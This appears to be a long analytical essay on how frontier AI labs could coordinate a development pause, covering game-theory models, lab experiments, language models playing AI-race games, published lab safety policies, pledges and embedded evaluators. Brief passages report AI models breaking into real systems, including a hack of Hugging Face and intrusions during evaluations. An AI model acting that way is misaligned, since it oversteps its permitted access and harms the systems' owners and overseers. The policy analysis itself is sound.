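Labs that consider the danger modest would therefore need to see each other's development almost as it happens, while labs that consider it severe could tolerate long delays. Because lab leaders disagree about the danger, they may also disagree about how much openness a joint slowdown needs. The model leaves out this disagreement because it assumes both labs know the hazard.

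### How real lags differ

The formal model assumes that a hidden AI model has no effect until its release, but real unreleased models are already in use. Mills reports that they were responsible for some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including the hack of the AI company Hugging Face. If hidden models are dangerous from the start, a lab that cheats takes on the risk sooner, which makes cheating somewhat less attractive. But a lab can also use hidden models to help build their successors. It could then develop faster than the formal model's top speed, and its secret lead would be larger than (1 − g)L. AI apparently accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, so the larger lead may well affect the incentive to cheat more than the earlier risk does.

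The model also fixes the lag, so rivals always discover cheating after a time L. A real lab decides when to release an AI model and could delay indefinitely. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects these delays to grow. A public release requires safeguards, interfaces and legal work that a lab doesn't need for its own research, and the leading lab may expect to earn more by reaching superintelligence first than by selling its current models. Patel adds that as progress speeds up, the same delay in months hides a larger difference in ability. However, leaks, departing employees and published results can all reveal a hidden model before its release, so the lag that matters for the equilibrium is the time until a rival finds out.

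### When knowing a rival's position makes a race more dangerous

Shorter lags look good in this model, but Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) found that teams skimp on safety when they know too much about a rival's progress. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) also studied how incomplete information about rivals' capabilities affects investment in safety.

An invented example shows how such knowledge can do harm. Two labs compete for a prize worth 10, and each can be careful or hasty. Haste gives a lab a small boost, but it adds ten percentage points to the chance of a disaster in which each lab would lose 20, so it adds 2 to the lab's expected loss. If the labs are level, haste raises a lab's chance of winning by 50 percentage points, which is worth 5, so both are hasty. If one lab is far ahead, haste can't change the winner, so both are careful.

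Now suppose the labs don't know how far apart they are. If they think there is a 20% chance that they are level, haste gains them 1 on average and loses them 2, so they are careful. Telling them the truth would make them hasty in the 20% of cases in which they are level. If they think that chance is 60%, haste gains them 3 on average, so they are always hasty. Telling them the truth would then make them careful in the 40% of cases in which they are not level. Knowledge of capabilities is therefore dangerous mainly when labs would be careful without it.

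Other research supports parts of this. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports that participants found unsafe development attractive when it offered a chance to recover from a disadvantage. A lab can respond this way only if it knows it is behind. In Roussel and colleagues' moratorium model, moderate uncertainty about the technology widens the range in which a pause is rational, because neither side is sure it could win even by racing. A rival's impressive results could remove some of that uncertainty.

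*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding 2026) models a lab that can warn others by publishing proof that its system has a dangerous capability. The proof gives its rival a reason to be careful, but it also suggests that the lab is ahead. Suppose 70% of such findings come from advanced projects, and the rival will speed up if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that a published finding did. If labs published every finding, the rival would speed up each time. But advanced labs lose more when a rival speeds up, so they keep quiet more often, which makes a warning weaker evidence that the sender is ahead. Suppose also that a warning is worth 3 to the lab, and that a faster rival sets an advanced lab back by 4 and a less advanced one by 2. The model's formulas then imply that the rival speeds up after 55% of warnings. A subsidy that raised the value of warning to 4 would produce more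 warnings, but the rival would speed up after 73% of them.

Warning may still be better than silence. Ding also shows that if a lab warns only to prevent an accident that would hurt it too, voluntary warnings reduce the overall risk of an accident, even counting the rival's response. Such a lab would accept faster competition only if the warning did more good than harm. If the lab also receives outside rewards for warning, its warnings may not reduce the overall risk.

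### Position and speed

The two lines of research disagree less than they seem to, because they concern different information. In the invented example, learning that they are level makes each lab prefer haste whatever the other does, so seeing the other's choice would not help in a race run only once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the labs know from the start that they are level, and the lag hides only what each has done since. A shorter lag helps because a lab that speeds up will face a response before it has built much of a lead.

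In practice it is hard to reveal a lab's speed without also revealing its position. Two readings of a rival's capability, taken a few months apart, show how fast it is progressing and also where it stands. On the published loss curves, the latest point gives a lab's position and the slope gives its speed. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Pachocki acknowledged that publication "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but he thought shared safety measures were more urgent.

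The curves are also an imperfect guide to a lab's speed. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. A lab could keep its curve flat while its models continued to improve. Anthropic redacted METR's evidence on the grounds that it could accelerate other developers. That concern may involve a third kind of information, knowledge of how a lab achieved its results, which rivals could use even if they already knew the lab's position and speed. To respond to cheating, a rival needs to know only the lab's speed, which an evaluator working inside the lab could confirm without publishing the lab's position or methods.

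## How people and labs respond to rivals' visible choices

Most of the results so far assume that each lab works out its best response to what it sees and expects its rivals to do the same. Economists have tested parts of this assumption by paying volunteers to play coordination games, and two 2026 studies put people and language models into simplified AI races. The labs' own conduct in 2026 is harder to interpret because several labs often react to the same news at once. Some labs have also published rules for how they will respond to rivals.

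### Public and private information in the laboratory

With an accurate public report on θ, joint pausing and joint racing can both be equilibria, while private readings alone usually leave only one. Public information should therefore make outcomes harder to predict. But Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004) compared public and private information in *The Theory of Global Games on Test* and found outcomes about equally predictable under both.

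Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2002), in *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture*, an earlier version of the study, report 25 sessions with 345 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona. In groups of fifteen, the students chose repeatedly between a safe payment and a risky joint action. The joint action paid Y, a random number between 10 and 90, if enough of the group chose it, and nothing otherwise. The higher Y was, the fewer players the action needed. In most sessions it needed ten of the fifteen when Y was 40 and five when Y was 60. In 13 sessions, everyone saw Y. In the other 12, each player saw only a private reading of Y, which could be off by up to 10 points. For AI labs, the joint action would be a pause, and a high Y would mean the pause needs few labs.

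About 92% of the time, a first-time player's ten choices in a round fitted a threshold rule ("join if the number is high enough") and included no choice that was bound to do worse than the alternative. This share was similar in both conditions. The next table compares the average thresholds with the theory.

| Safe payment | Lowest possible equilibrium threshold | Theory's prediction with private readings | Observed with private readings | Observed with public Y |
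|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 41.8 | 44.2 | 40.5 |
| 50 | 50 | 66.0 | 54.7 | 52.8 |

The theory matched players' behavior well when the safe payment was 20. When it was 50, players joined at values of Y far below the prediction, so they trusted one another more than the theory predicted.

With a safe payment of 20 and a public Y, any threshold from 20 to 76 was an equilibrium. The nine first-time groups in this condition settled on thresholds between about 33 and 48, and the ten groups with private readings settled between about 38 and 50. So groups that faced the same facts behaved differently, but public information did not noticeably widen the differences. Within a group, public information may even have made success easier to predict. The range of Y over which successes and failures were mixed, or their boundary was unclear, averaged 2.6 points with public information and 3.7 with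 private readings.

Public information also made players slightly more willing to join. It lowered thresholds by about 2.5 points, which raised the chance of a successful joint action by about 3 percentage points.

Unlike labs, these players had eight rounds under the same rules and learned after each round how many others had joined, so a group could find a threshold by practice. But they never saw one another's choices before deciding, so the experiment tests the effect of public information about θ, not of visible pauses.

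Past success also mattered. Some groups began with a safe payment of 50, where success near their threshold needed only about seven of the fifteen players. When the payment then fell to 20, they used thresholds about 5 points lower than groups that had started at 20. Heinemann and colleagues suggest that these players had learned from early success to trust the group. They also cite experiments by Van Huyck and co-authors, where pairs of players reached the best equilibrium even in unfavourable games. Groups of 14 to 16 did so only after coordinating well on another task. The number of frontier labs is between these two group sizes.

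Public information can still destabilise players that learn by trial and error. In *AI Coordination and Self-fulfilling Financial Crises*, Yang (2024) simulated traders that learn this way from their own profits. Public information made their thresholds vary more across 1,000 sessions, and they sometimes coordinated on irrelevant news. The stability in the human experiments may therefore come from how people reason rather than from the game.

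### Letting players wait

In *Coordination via delay*, Jin, Zhou and Brandenburger (2023) let players see early moves in a four-player stag hunt. Each player gets 55 if all four cooperate, 5 for cooperating when anyone else does not, and 45 for playing safe. Cooperating therefore pays off only for a player who is at least 80% confident that the other three will cooperate. With private signals, cooperation that needs all four players survives only if the required confidence is below 25%, so the theoretical prediction is that players play safe.

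When 21 fixed groups chose simultaneously for 15 rounds, they fully cooperated 14% of the time. In another 21 groups, each round had two stages. In the first, players could either commit to playing safe or wait. Those who waited learned whether anyone had played safe, then chose. These groups fully cooperated more than 60% of the time.

The usual strategy was to wait and then cooperate only if nobody had played safe. Jin and colleagues explain that this works because someone who wanted the safe payment could have taken it immediately, so a player who waits probably means to cooperate.

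In further sessions, players moved between groups of four from round to round. When they chose simultaneously, they cooperated fully only 0.6% of the time. The option to wait raised this rate by about 17 percentage points, but average earnings did not rise significantly because more players also cooperated in groups that failed.

Jin and colleagues also varied which early choice was final. Players in these versions saw exact numbers and stayed in fixed groups. In the table, playing safe stands for racing, and cooperating stands for pausing.

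| Early choice that was final | Change in the rate of full cooperation | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None (simultaneous choice) | – | 42.2 |
| Racing | +43 points | 48.7 |
| Neither, but early choices were visible | +24 points, not significant | 46.4 |
| Pausing | +10 points, not significant | 42.6 |

The last row need not contradict the earlier result that a visible, irreversible pause can rule out joint racing, because that result depends on labs having enough time to follow one another. This game had only two stages, so a player who committed first left the other three with a coordination problem of their own. Players' most common plan was to wait and join only if all three others had already committed. The theory predicts full cooperation with two players, but Jin and colleagues tested only groups of four.

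The setup in the third row is closest to that of labs watching one another's provisional choices. Visibility significantly raised average payoffs there, but there were only 12 such groups. Jin and colleagues also cite an experiment by Avoyan and Ramos in which random chances to revise a choice before it became final improved coordination.

The most successful version resembles a situation in which labs have not yet released anything and cannot take back a release once they make it. But a lab's silence is a weaker signal than a player's waiting, because the lab may still be racing in private.

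Waiting also worked less well after someone had abused it by playing safe at the last moment in a round where nobody had done so early. In fixed groups, players who had waited and cooperated in such a round were 43 percentage points less likely to use the same strategy in the next one.

### People in a simplified AI race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* deals more directly with AI, but its payoffs are less like those of a coordination game. It paired 338 online participants as rival companies. A safe move advanced a company by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5. An unsafe move also paid 1.4 more that round, whatever the rival did. After the fifth round, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The company in front at the end won 100, or the two split it if they were level. A winner could then lose all its earnings, and the probability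 of this rose with its share of unsafe moves, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Players could see their rival's last move, progress and accumulated risk throughout.

The two planned hypotheses failed. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The main findings come from analyses added afterwards:

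- If a player had just played safe and was level with the rival, an unsafe move by the rival raised the odds of an unsafe reply by 80–90%.
- If both had just played safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter. This result was statistically significant only in the version that also accounted for a player's first move.
- If a player had just played unsafe and the rival safe, the estimated effect of a lead went the other way.

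The evidence that people copy unsafe moves is stronger than the evidence that falling behind makes them reckless. Neither effect is certain to be causal, because both players' earlier choices affect what happens later.

Unsafe play is dominant within each round, but the race as a whole can look different. Suppose the maximum risk is 60% and each company has to play the same way throughout. Its expected payoffs are:

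| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Always safe** | 59 | 5.4 |
| **Always unsafe** | 48.6 | 27.2 |

This is a stag hunt, since the best reply to either plan is to copy it. But the participants could change course every round. Against a rival that always plays safe, a single unsafe move wins the whole prize at little risk, raising the payoff from 59 to about 100. Joint safety can therefore last only if players respond to unsafe moves.

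Fernández Domingos and Han, who ran the experiment, compared four simple strategies, two of which copy the rival's last move. At maximum risks of 10% and 60%, both players play unsafe throughout in equilibrium. At 90%, both start safe and then copy each other's last move. Since each risk level has only one pattern of equilibrium play among these strategies, the experiment can't show which equilibrium people choose when joint pausing and joint racing are both equilibria.

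In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, labs keep pacing because each expects that if it races, the other will too. The experiment supports this ingredient of a joint slowdown, since many participants responded to unsafe moves with unsafe moves of their own. But participants in every pair could see all of each other's moves, so we cannot tell from the experiment how much visibility itself changed their behaviour.

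### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) gave the same race to seven language models and compared 420 records of their play with 340 records of human play. Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe move 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

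GPT-5.4-nano, at 54%, came closest to the human average, but people's individual rates covered nearly the whole range, while most models stayed within a narrow band. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns. People produced all eleven, whereas every Claude Opus 5 sequence fell into one of two, both starting with a safe move by each side. Some of this narrowness may come from self-play, since a model playing a copy of itself meets less varied opponents than a person does.

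The rival's last move best predicted what people and Claude Sonnet 5 would do next. The best predictor was the gap in progress for GPT-5-nano and the risk level for two of the Gemini models. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano played unsafe more often when it was last (33%) than when it led (20%). When the prompt described its executive as highly risk-seeking, it played unsafe more often when it led (63%) than when it was last (50%).

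A language model can produce plausible moves without keeping track of the game. In a separate test of a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, Pham and colleagues found that it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. Researchers who simulate frontier labs with language models would probably learn more about the models they chose than about the labs.

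### What rivals did in 2026

When one lab's restraint follows another's, the second lab may be responding to the first, or both may be responding to the same danger. OpenAI halted some work in the summer of 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, in response to its own models. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI paused two weeks of reinforcement learning meant to prepare models for deployment. In mid-August, its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. OpenAI had also paused work related to Astra, a forthcoming system, after judging that Astra might have reached a critical level of hacking ability.

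After OpenAI disclosed the breach, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had broken into real systems during evaluations. The sequence suggests that OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for such evidence or to disclose it, but it does not show that OpenAI's halt in training did. Anthropic's own incidents also gave it a reason to delay training, so it might have done so even if OpenAI had kept training.

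Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos in April is also hard to interpret, because it revealed a dangerous capability and Anthropic's restraint at the same time. A rival that became more careful could have been responding to either, and a rival that sped up could have been trying to match the capability. Axios reports that the news also prompted the Trump administration to act as the industry's gatekeeper. Rivals that held models back after that had to consider the government as well as Anthropic.

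Busy release schedules produce clusters by chance, so the closely spaced releases of autumn 2026 may not have been a race. Suppose a lab has four rivals, each of which releases a model every six weeks on average, at random times. Even if the labs ignore each other, there is a 49% chance that at least one rival will release a model in the week after any release by the lab. Labs can bring a planned launch forward by a few days, but they can't build a frontier model in that time. A quick release after a rival's may therefore show that a lab changed its launch date in response, but not that it changed its development plans.

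A lab's reaction is easier to identify when the lab names the rival's action it is responding to. OpenAI did this when it promised to match Anthropic on access for evaluators, and Anthropic did it when it published its loss record after OpenAI published its own. Both labs were matching a rival's openness, not a pause.

Anthropic has also responded to rivals' racing. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company's first safety policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive saying that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead".

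### Published response rules

The replacement, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), sets out how the company will respond to competitors in three situations. The version in the table took effect on 8 July. "Highly capable" models are roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| What Anthropic has good evidence of | What it commits to do |
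|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and no competitor soon will | Delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models, now or soon, can make strong safety arguments | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it can |
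| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Under the second rule, Anthropic responds to rivals' safety measures, not to a pause itself. A rival that stops developing highly capable models drops out of the group that Anthropic has to check. But if every rival stopped, the first rule could apply, and Anthropic would have to hold back until it could make its safety case. After that it could go ahead even if its rivals were still paused, so the rule only commits it to using a lead for safety.

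Both rules require a lot of evidence. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether a situation applies, and this is harder to judge when models are unreleased. The second rule also does not apply if even one relevant competitor has weak safeguards. If each of four rivals independently had an 80% chance of having strong safeguards, the chance that all four did would be only 41%. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but it does not commit to doing so.

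OpenAI says in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

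Only a rival's release triggers this clause, so a dangerous model that a rival uses only internally would not. Under the clause, OpenAI offers nothing in return for a rival's restraint. One careless release is enough to trigger it, whereas Anthropic's second rule requires good conduct from every relevant rival. Every other lab would also learn from the public acknowledgement that OpenAI had changed its requirements. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach, but by August the company was rewriting it, so the clause may change.

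Google DeepMind describes the same dependence on rivals in more general terms. According to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, the company acknowledges in its *Frontier Safety Framework* that its security measures deliver their full benefit only if the industry adopts them broadly. This acknowledgement does not commit the company to any particular response to rivals' choices.

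If every lab adopted Anthropic's second rule, there would be two stable outcomes. Either all labs would have strong safeguards and each would have to keep its own as strong as the others', or none would and the rule would require nothing of them. The rule would help preserve strong safeguards once every lab had them, but it would not oblige any lab to adopt them first. Only the first rule could do that, and only for a lab with a clear lead.

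## What this means for designing a coordinated pause

Whether seeing rivals' choices helps or hinders a joint pause depends on what labs see, how soon they see it and whether they can reverse their own decisions. The table lists the main cases and what would most likely bring about a joint pause in each.

| What labs can see | Can they undo the move? | Equilibria | What would move labs to a joint pause |
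|---|---|---|---|
| Only their own private estimates of θ | Makes no difference | One, which is racing unless the pause needs few labs or costs little | A lower cost of pausing |
| Roughly how many rivals have provisionally paused | Yes | Several | A shared expectation, such as an agreed trigger |
| The same accurate report or announcement | Makes no difference | Several, unless the news is very good or very bad | Good public news about the pause's chances, or a shared expectation |
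| A rival's final decision to stop, soon after it happens | No | Joint racing drops out if labs are few and trust one another enough | One lab going first |
| A rival's final decision to stop, long after it happens | No | Permanent racing returns, sometimes alongside a joint stop | Faster news |
| Releases, but not development | Yes | Racing always, and a joint slowdown too if the danger is great enough and cheating comes to light soon enough | Earlier discovery of hidden work |

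The table assumes that a lab would rather pause than race if its rivals paused. If it would rather race even then, both now and in the long run, only changing the payoffs would help.

Having several equilibria puts a pause at risk when it needs only a few labs to take part (one in five in the running example), but makes it possible when it needs most of them (four in five). A frontier pause probably needs most labs, since one or two that carried on could push the frontier forward by themselves. Its supporters therefore need several equilibria to exist, but they also have to get the labs to the one where enough of them pause, and keep them there.

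### A false alarm

Suppose five labs have paused, the pause needs all five, and the full cost of 0.7 is still to come. The labs trust one another, except that four of them see a 10% chance that the fifth, lab A, is secretly still training. Those four are 90% confident that the pause will hold, so they stay in it.

Lab A then releases a stronger model. The others think there was an 80% chance of such a release if A was still training, and a 10% chance if A had stopped, since it might have had a finished model in stock. The probability that A is cheating rises to

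(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.08/0.17, or about 47%

The other labs' confidence in the pause falls to 53%. They need 70% to stay, so they leave, even though A has more likely than not kept its word. A rumour with the same error rates would have the same effect. Even a lab that knows A's model is an old one would leave, because it would expect the labs that don't know this to leave.

The pause is sturdier if it needs only four of the five labs, because it can then survive one defection. Each lab's decision depends mostly on the three others that saw the release, and a lab stays if it thinks each of them is at least 79% likely to stay. Staying and leaving are then both equilibria, so the alarm might still end the pause, but that is no longer inevitable.

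A pause is most fragile at the start, when the labs have borne the least of its cost. Halfway through, only 0.35 of the cost remains, and if the benefit still lies ahead, a lab needs only 35% confidence to continue. The same release would then leave the pause intact.

Labs could easily prevent this alarm by listing their finished but unreleased models when the pause begins. Anthropic's loss curves already include some unreleased models, so such a list would not be a big change.

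### A trigger that every lab recognises

If each lab would pause as long as it expected the others to pause, the labs need a shared reason to expect one another to pause. The economist Thomas Schelling used the term *focal point* for an option that stands out to everyone. A date or a test result can serve as one without changing any lab's payoffs.

*Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper by Alaga and Schuett from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), proposes a failed safety test as the trigger for a pause. A developer whose model showed sufficiently dangerous capabilities would stop training and deploying that model and similar ones. Other developers would hear of the result and do the same with their similar models. They would all resume only after analysing the danger and meeting agreed safety thresholds. The paper describes four versions: voluntary pausing under public pressure, an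 agreement among developers, a single auditor that tests every participant's models, and a legal requirement.

The scheme leaves open how dangerous a result must be and which models count as similar. This is a serious gap, because private disagreement about a trigger can bring back the infection argument. Suppose a pause works only if two labs both pause, each lab needs to be 70% confident that the other will, and the rule is to pause if a danger score passes 50. Each lab runs its own slightly inaccurate test. A lab that gets 51 is only a little more than half sure that its rival's score has also passed 50, so it keeps racing. Its rival can work this out, so a score of 52 may not be enough either, and the effective trigger keeps rising until the danger is so great that a lab would stop alone. This problem disappears if a single auditor publishes one score that both labs see. On this theory,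 the auditor version is therefore better than separate tests.

How labs hear of the result matters for the same reason. Alaga and Schuett suggest that the developer could notify its rivals directly, announce the result publicly, or tell a third party that passes it on. A public announcement works best because each lab then knows that the others have heard.

Without a shared trigger, labs can reach different decisions about pausing, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in August 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the company's slowdown that summer to the Hugging Face breach and early evidence about Astra. Within the same few days, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Both decisions may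 have been reasonable, but each lab applied its own test to its own models. Under the GovAI scheme, a failed test at OpenAI would have committed Anthropic to pausing any similar model.

The labs have since called for common rules but have not agreed on any. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *AI leaders beg* that, on 30 November alone, Amodei published his second essay, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on superintelligence, and Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control. The timing made their shared concern public, but a lab that wanted to act on it that evening could not have known which limit its rivals would observe.

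### What a common limit should measure

In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman want labs to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, with safeguards required before each step up. A week earlier, Pachocki (2026) had argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for using perplexity as a shared measure. Perplexity expresses pretraining loss, and a lower figure means that a model predicts text better. Developers would commit to keeping their models' perplexity above a common limit until they reached a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI.

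A number has a clear advantage over a word like "dangerous" as a focal point, but the labs would still have to measure it the same way. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, note that OpenAI's published figures come from a test set drawn from its own codebase. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set.

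It is harder to ensure that a lab observing the limit is really holding back. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit, which he thinks a complete system would have to offset. Lorica (2026) writes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that one of Anthropic's worries is that labs would try to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Lorica points to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, with roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

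Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates how much this loophole matters. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier. If the same ratio held at the leading labs, which Ivanov says is far from certain, a perplexity cap could at most halve the speed of progress.

A lab could also cheat on the measure itself. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot this trick at once, but might struggle to tell whether a new training objective or an unusual way of splitting up text was an evasion or ordinary research.

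Larsen and colleagues also worry about *overhang*, the progress that labs make but don't use while a limit is in force. Suppose a cap halves the pace for a year while research on better pretraining continues. The labs then gain about six months' worth of capability, and up to six more may be waiting for whichever lab breaks the cap first. The temptation to defect therefore grows each month the cap lasts, whereas the pause in the false-alarm example became sturdier over time. Larsen and colleagues still favour the cap because it would slow development and give labs a standard to improve on, but they would favour it more if it also restrained the unused research.

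### Pledges that bind only if enough labs sign

A lab that fears pausing alone could sign a pledge that takes effect only if enough others sign. Economists call this an *assurance contract*. In the running example, a lab that joins a failed pause loses 0.7. If the pledge binds only when the signers are numerous enough for the pause to hold, that loss disappears:

| | Enough labs sign | Too few labs sign |
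|---|---|---|
| **The lab signs** | 1 − c = 0.3 | 0 |
| **The lab refuses** | 0 | 0 |

Signing is never worse than refusing and is sometimes better, so a lab no longer needs 70% confidence in its rivals. Any chance that enough of them will sign is a reason for the lab to sign too.

Nobody signing is still an equilibrium, because a single signature on an otherwise empty pledge changes nothing, but it is a weak one. If legal fees and embarrassment lower a signer's payoff by 0.01, a lab signs as soon as it sees more than about a 3% chance of gaining the 0.3. The economist Alexander Tabarrok has proposed removing this obstacle by having a sponsor pay the signers a small amount if too few sign. If the payment is larger than the loss from signing, a lab does better by signing in both columns. If all the labs reason this way, the pledge takes effect and the sponsor pays nothing.

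These results depend on several conditions. The first concerns θ, the number of labs a pause needs. Nobody knows exactly what it is, so although the pledge removes a lab's doubts about whether its rivals will join, it could take effect with too few signers and commit them to a pause that fails. If the pause has a probability f of failing despite having the required number of signers, signing is worth (1 − f) − 0.7, or 0.3 − f, so a lab gains from signing only if f is below 30%.

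Signers must also keep their word, but fast verification can reduce how much they need to trust each other. Suppose the pause needs all five labs and cheating is never detected. A lab then needs to be 70% confident that all four rivals will comply, or about 91% confident in each if their choices are independent. If cheating is instead detected within four weeks and releases the other labs from the pause, an honest lab in a year-long pause would lose only about 0.05 and would need only about 62% confidence in each rival.

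The last condition limits how much a lab can gain by free-riding. If a lab that refuses to sign still gets b when the others' pause holds, the zero in the table's bottom left cell becomes b, and signing remains the better choice only if b is at most 0.3. A pledge that takes effect only if every lab signs avoids this problem, because a lab that refuses then has no pause to benefit from. With five labs, such a pledge works at any cost below 1, while the limit with private signals alone is 0.2.

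But unanimity gives each lab a veto. If each of five labs has a 90% chance of signing, there is a 59% chance that all five sign and a 92% chance that at least four do. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, required ratification by 44 named states and was still not in force decades later. For AI labs, requiring four of the five to sign seems better if the benefit of staying out is small.

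No lab has yet offered a pledge of this kind. Anthropic's June offer to slow down if others verifiably did so has the right form, but it doesn't name the other labs, define what counts as verified, or bind anyone. GovAI's second version, in which developers agree in advance to pause under certain conditions, could include a minimum number of signers. Pachocki's proposal, as Kaplan describes it, has each lab adopt the common limits individually, so the first lab to adopt them would bear the loss that a conditional pledge avoids.

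### Evaluators inside the labs

Outside evaluators who work in a lab can see training that rivals can't. In his September essay, Amodei called such evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down and compared them to the supervisors regulators place in banks. ABC News reports that they would have offices, access badges and company laptops.

In the false-alarm example, a good evaluator could have saved the pause. Suppose the evaluator at lab A would notice secret training 95% of the time and would wrongly report it 1% of the time. After the release, the other labs put the chance that A is cheating at 47%. If the evaluator stated publicly that A had stopped training, that estimate would fall to about 4%, and the other labs would stay in the pause.

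More monitoring also brings more false alarms. If evaluators check five honest labs every month with the same 1% error rate, the chance of at least one false report in a year is 45%. If each lab has a 1% chance of cheating in a given month, a report of cheating is about as likely to be false as true. That leaves too little confidence to sustain a pause that needs every lab to take part. A second, independent check before any announcement would cut the yearly chance of a false report to about 0.6%, but it would also slow the response to real cheating.

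Deeper visibility into rival labs can backfire even when the information is accurate. Cotra and Denain found that the loss in OpenAI's published record had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. A rival that saw this could become alarmed and accept a joint slowdown, or it could conclude that OpenAI was racing and that it had to respond. Faster detection can also tempt each lab to wait for proof that the others have stopped, as in the model of irreversible stopping. Evaluators would therefore help most if the labs also agreed on an order or date for stopping.

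Evaluators would be essential for the waiting period in Amodei's second essay. Training and releases could continue during this period, although some accounts call it a 60- to 90-day pause. But a significantly more capable model could not be used to improve later frontier models until the period ended. Customers would not notice a violation, so a rival could learn of one only from somebody inside the lab.

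*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates what different measures would achieve, using medians from a model with wide uncertainty.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months to full automation of AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| Waiting period of 14 days, which Anthropic will try as an experiment | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks to the same milestones |
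| Delaying one pretraining run by 6 weeks while research continues | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities, probably a slight underestimate |

The waits in the table apply throughout the period of rapid AI-driven progress, not just once. Anthropic's six-week delay drew attention because it was easy to describe and looked like a sacrifice, but the less noticeable 14-day rule would slow progress several times as much. If labs match only each other's visible gestures, they could all appear to be holding back while hardly slowing down.

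### Making it cheaper to pause and costlier to race

The first three instruments mainly change what labs expect one another to do. A government can also change the payoffs, for example by lowering c. When labs can see one another's decisions, a small reduction may leave both equilibria in place, so a government may need a larger one to be sure of changing the outcome.

Suppose c is 0.7 and a lab that races while the others' pause holds gets 0.5. In a large group, racing is then always the better choice. Let t be the expected penalty for racing. By pausing instead of racing, a lab gains t − 0.2 if the pause holds and t − 0.7 if it fails. Three ranges follow:

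- With t below 0.2, racing is still dominant.
- With t between 0.2 and 0.7, joint pausing and joint racing are both equilibria.
- With t above 0.7, pausing is dominant and labs no longer need to coordinate.

A penalty in the middle range would need a trigger or pledge alongside it. The expected penalty, t, is the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught, so if inspectors detect only half of all violations, the fine has to be twice as large as it would be if they detected every one.

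The White House accord of September 2026 contains no such penalty. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement with six firms on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord gives no lab a new reason to pause, though it could give labs common practices to watch for.

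In November, Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, impose the waiting period, and control the pace of frontier development more generally. It would also let the government block training or deployment that posed an unacceptable risk. VandeHei and Allen quote him as writing, "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." They also point out that eleven weeks after his first essay there were no new laws and no real enforcement.

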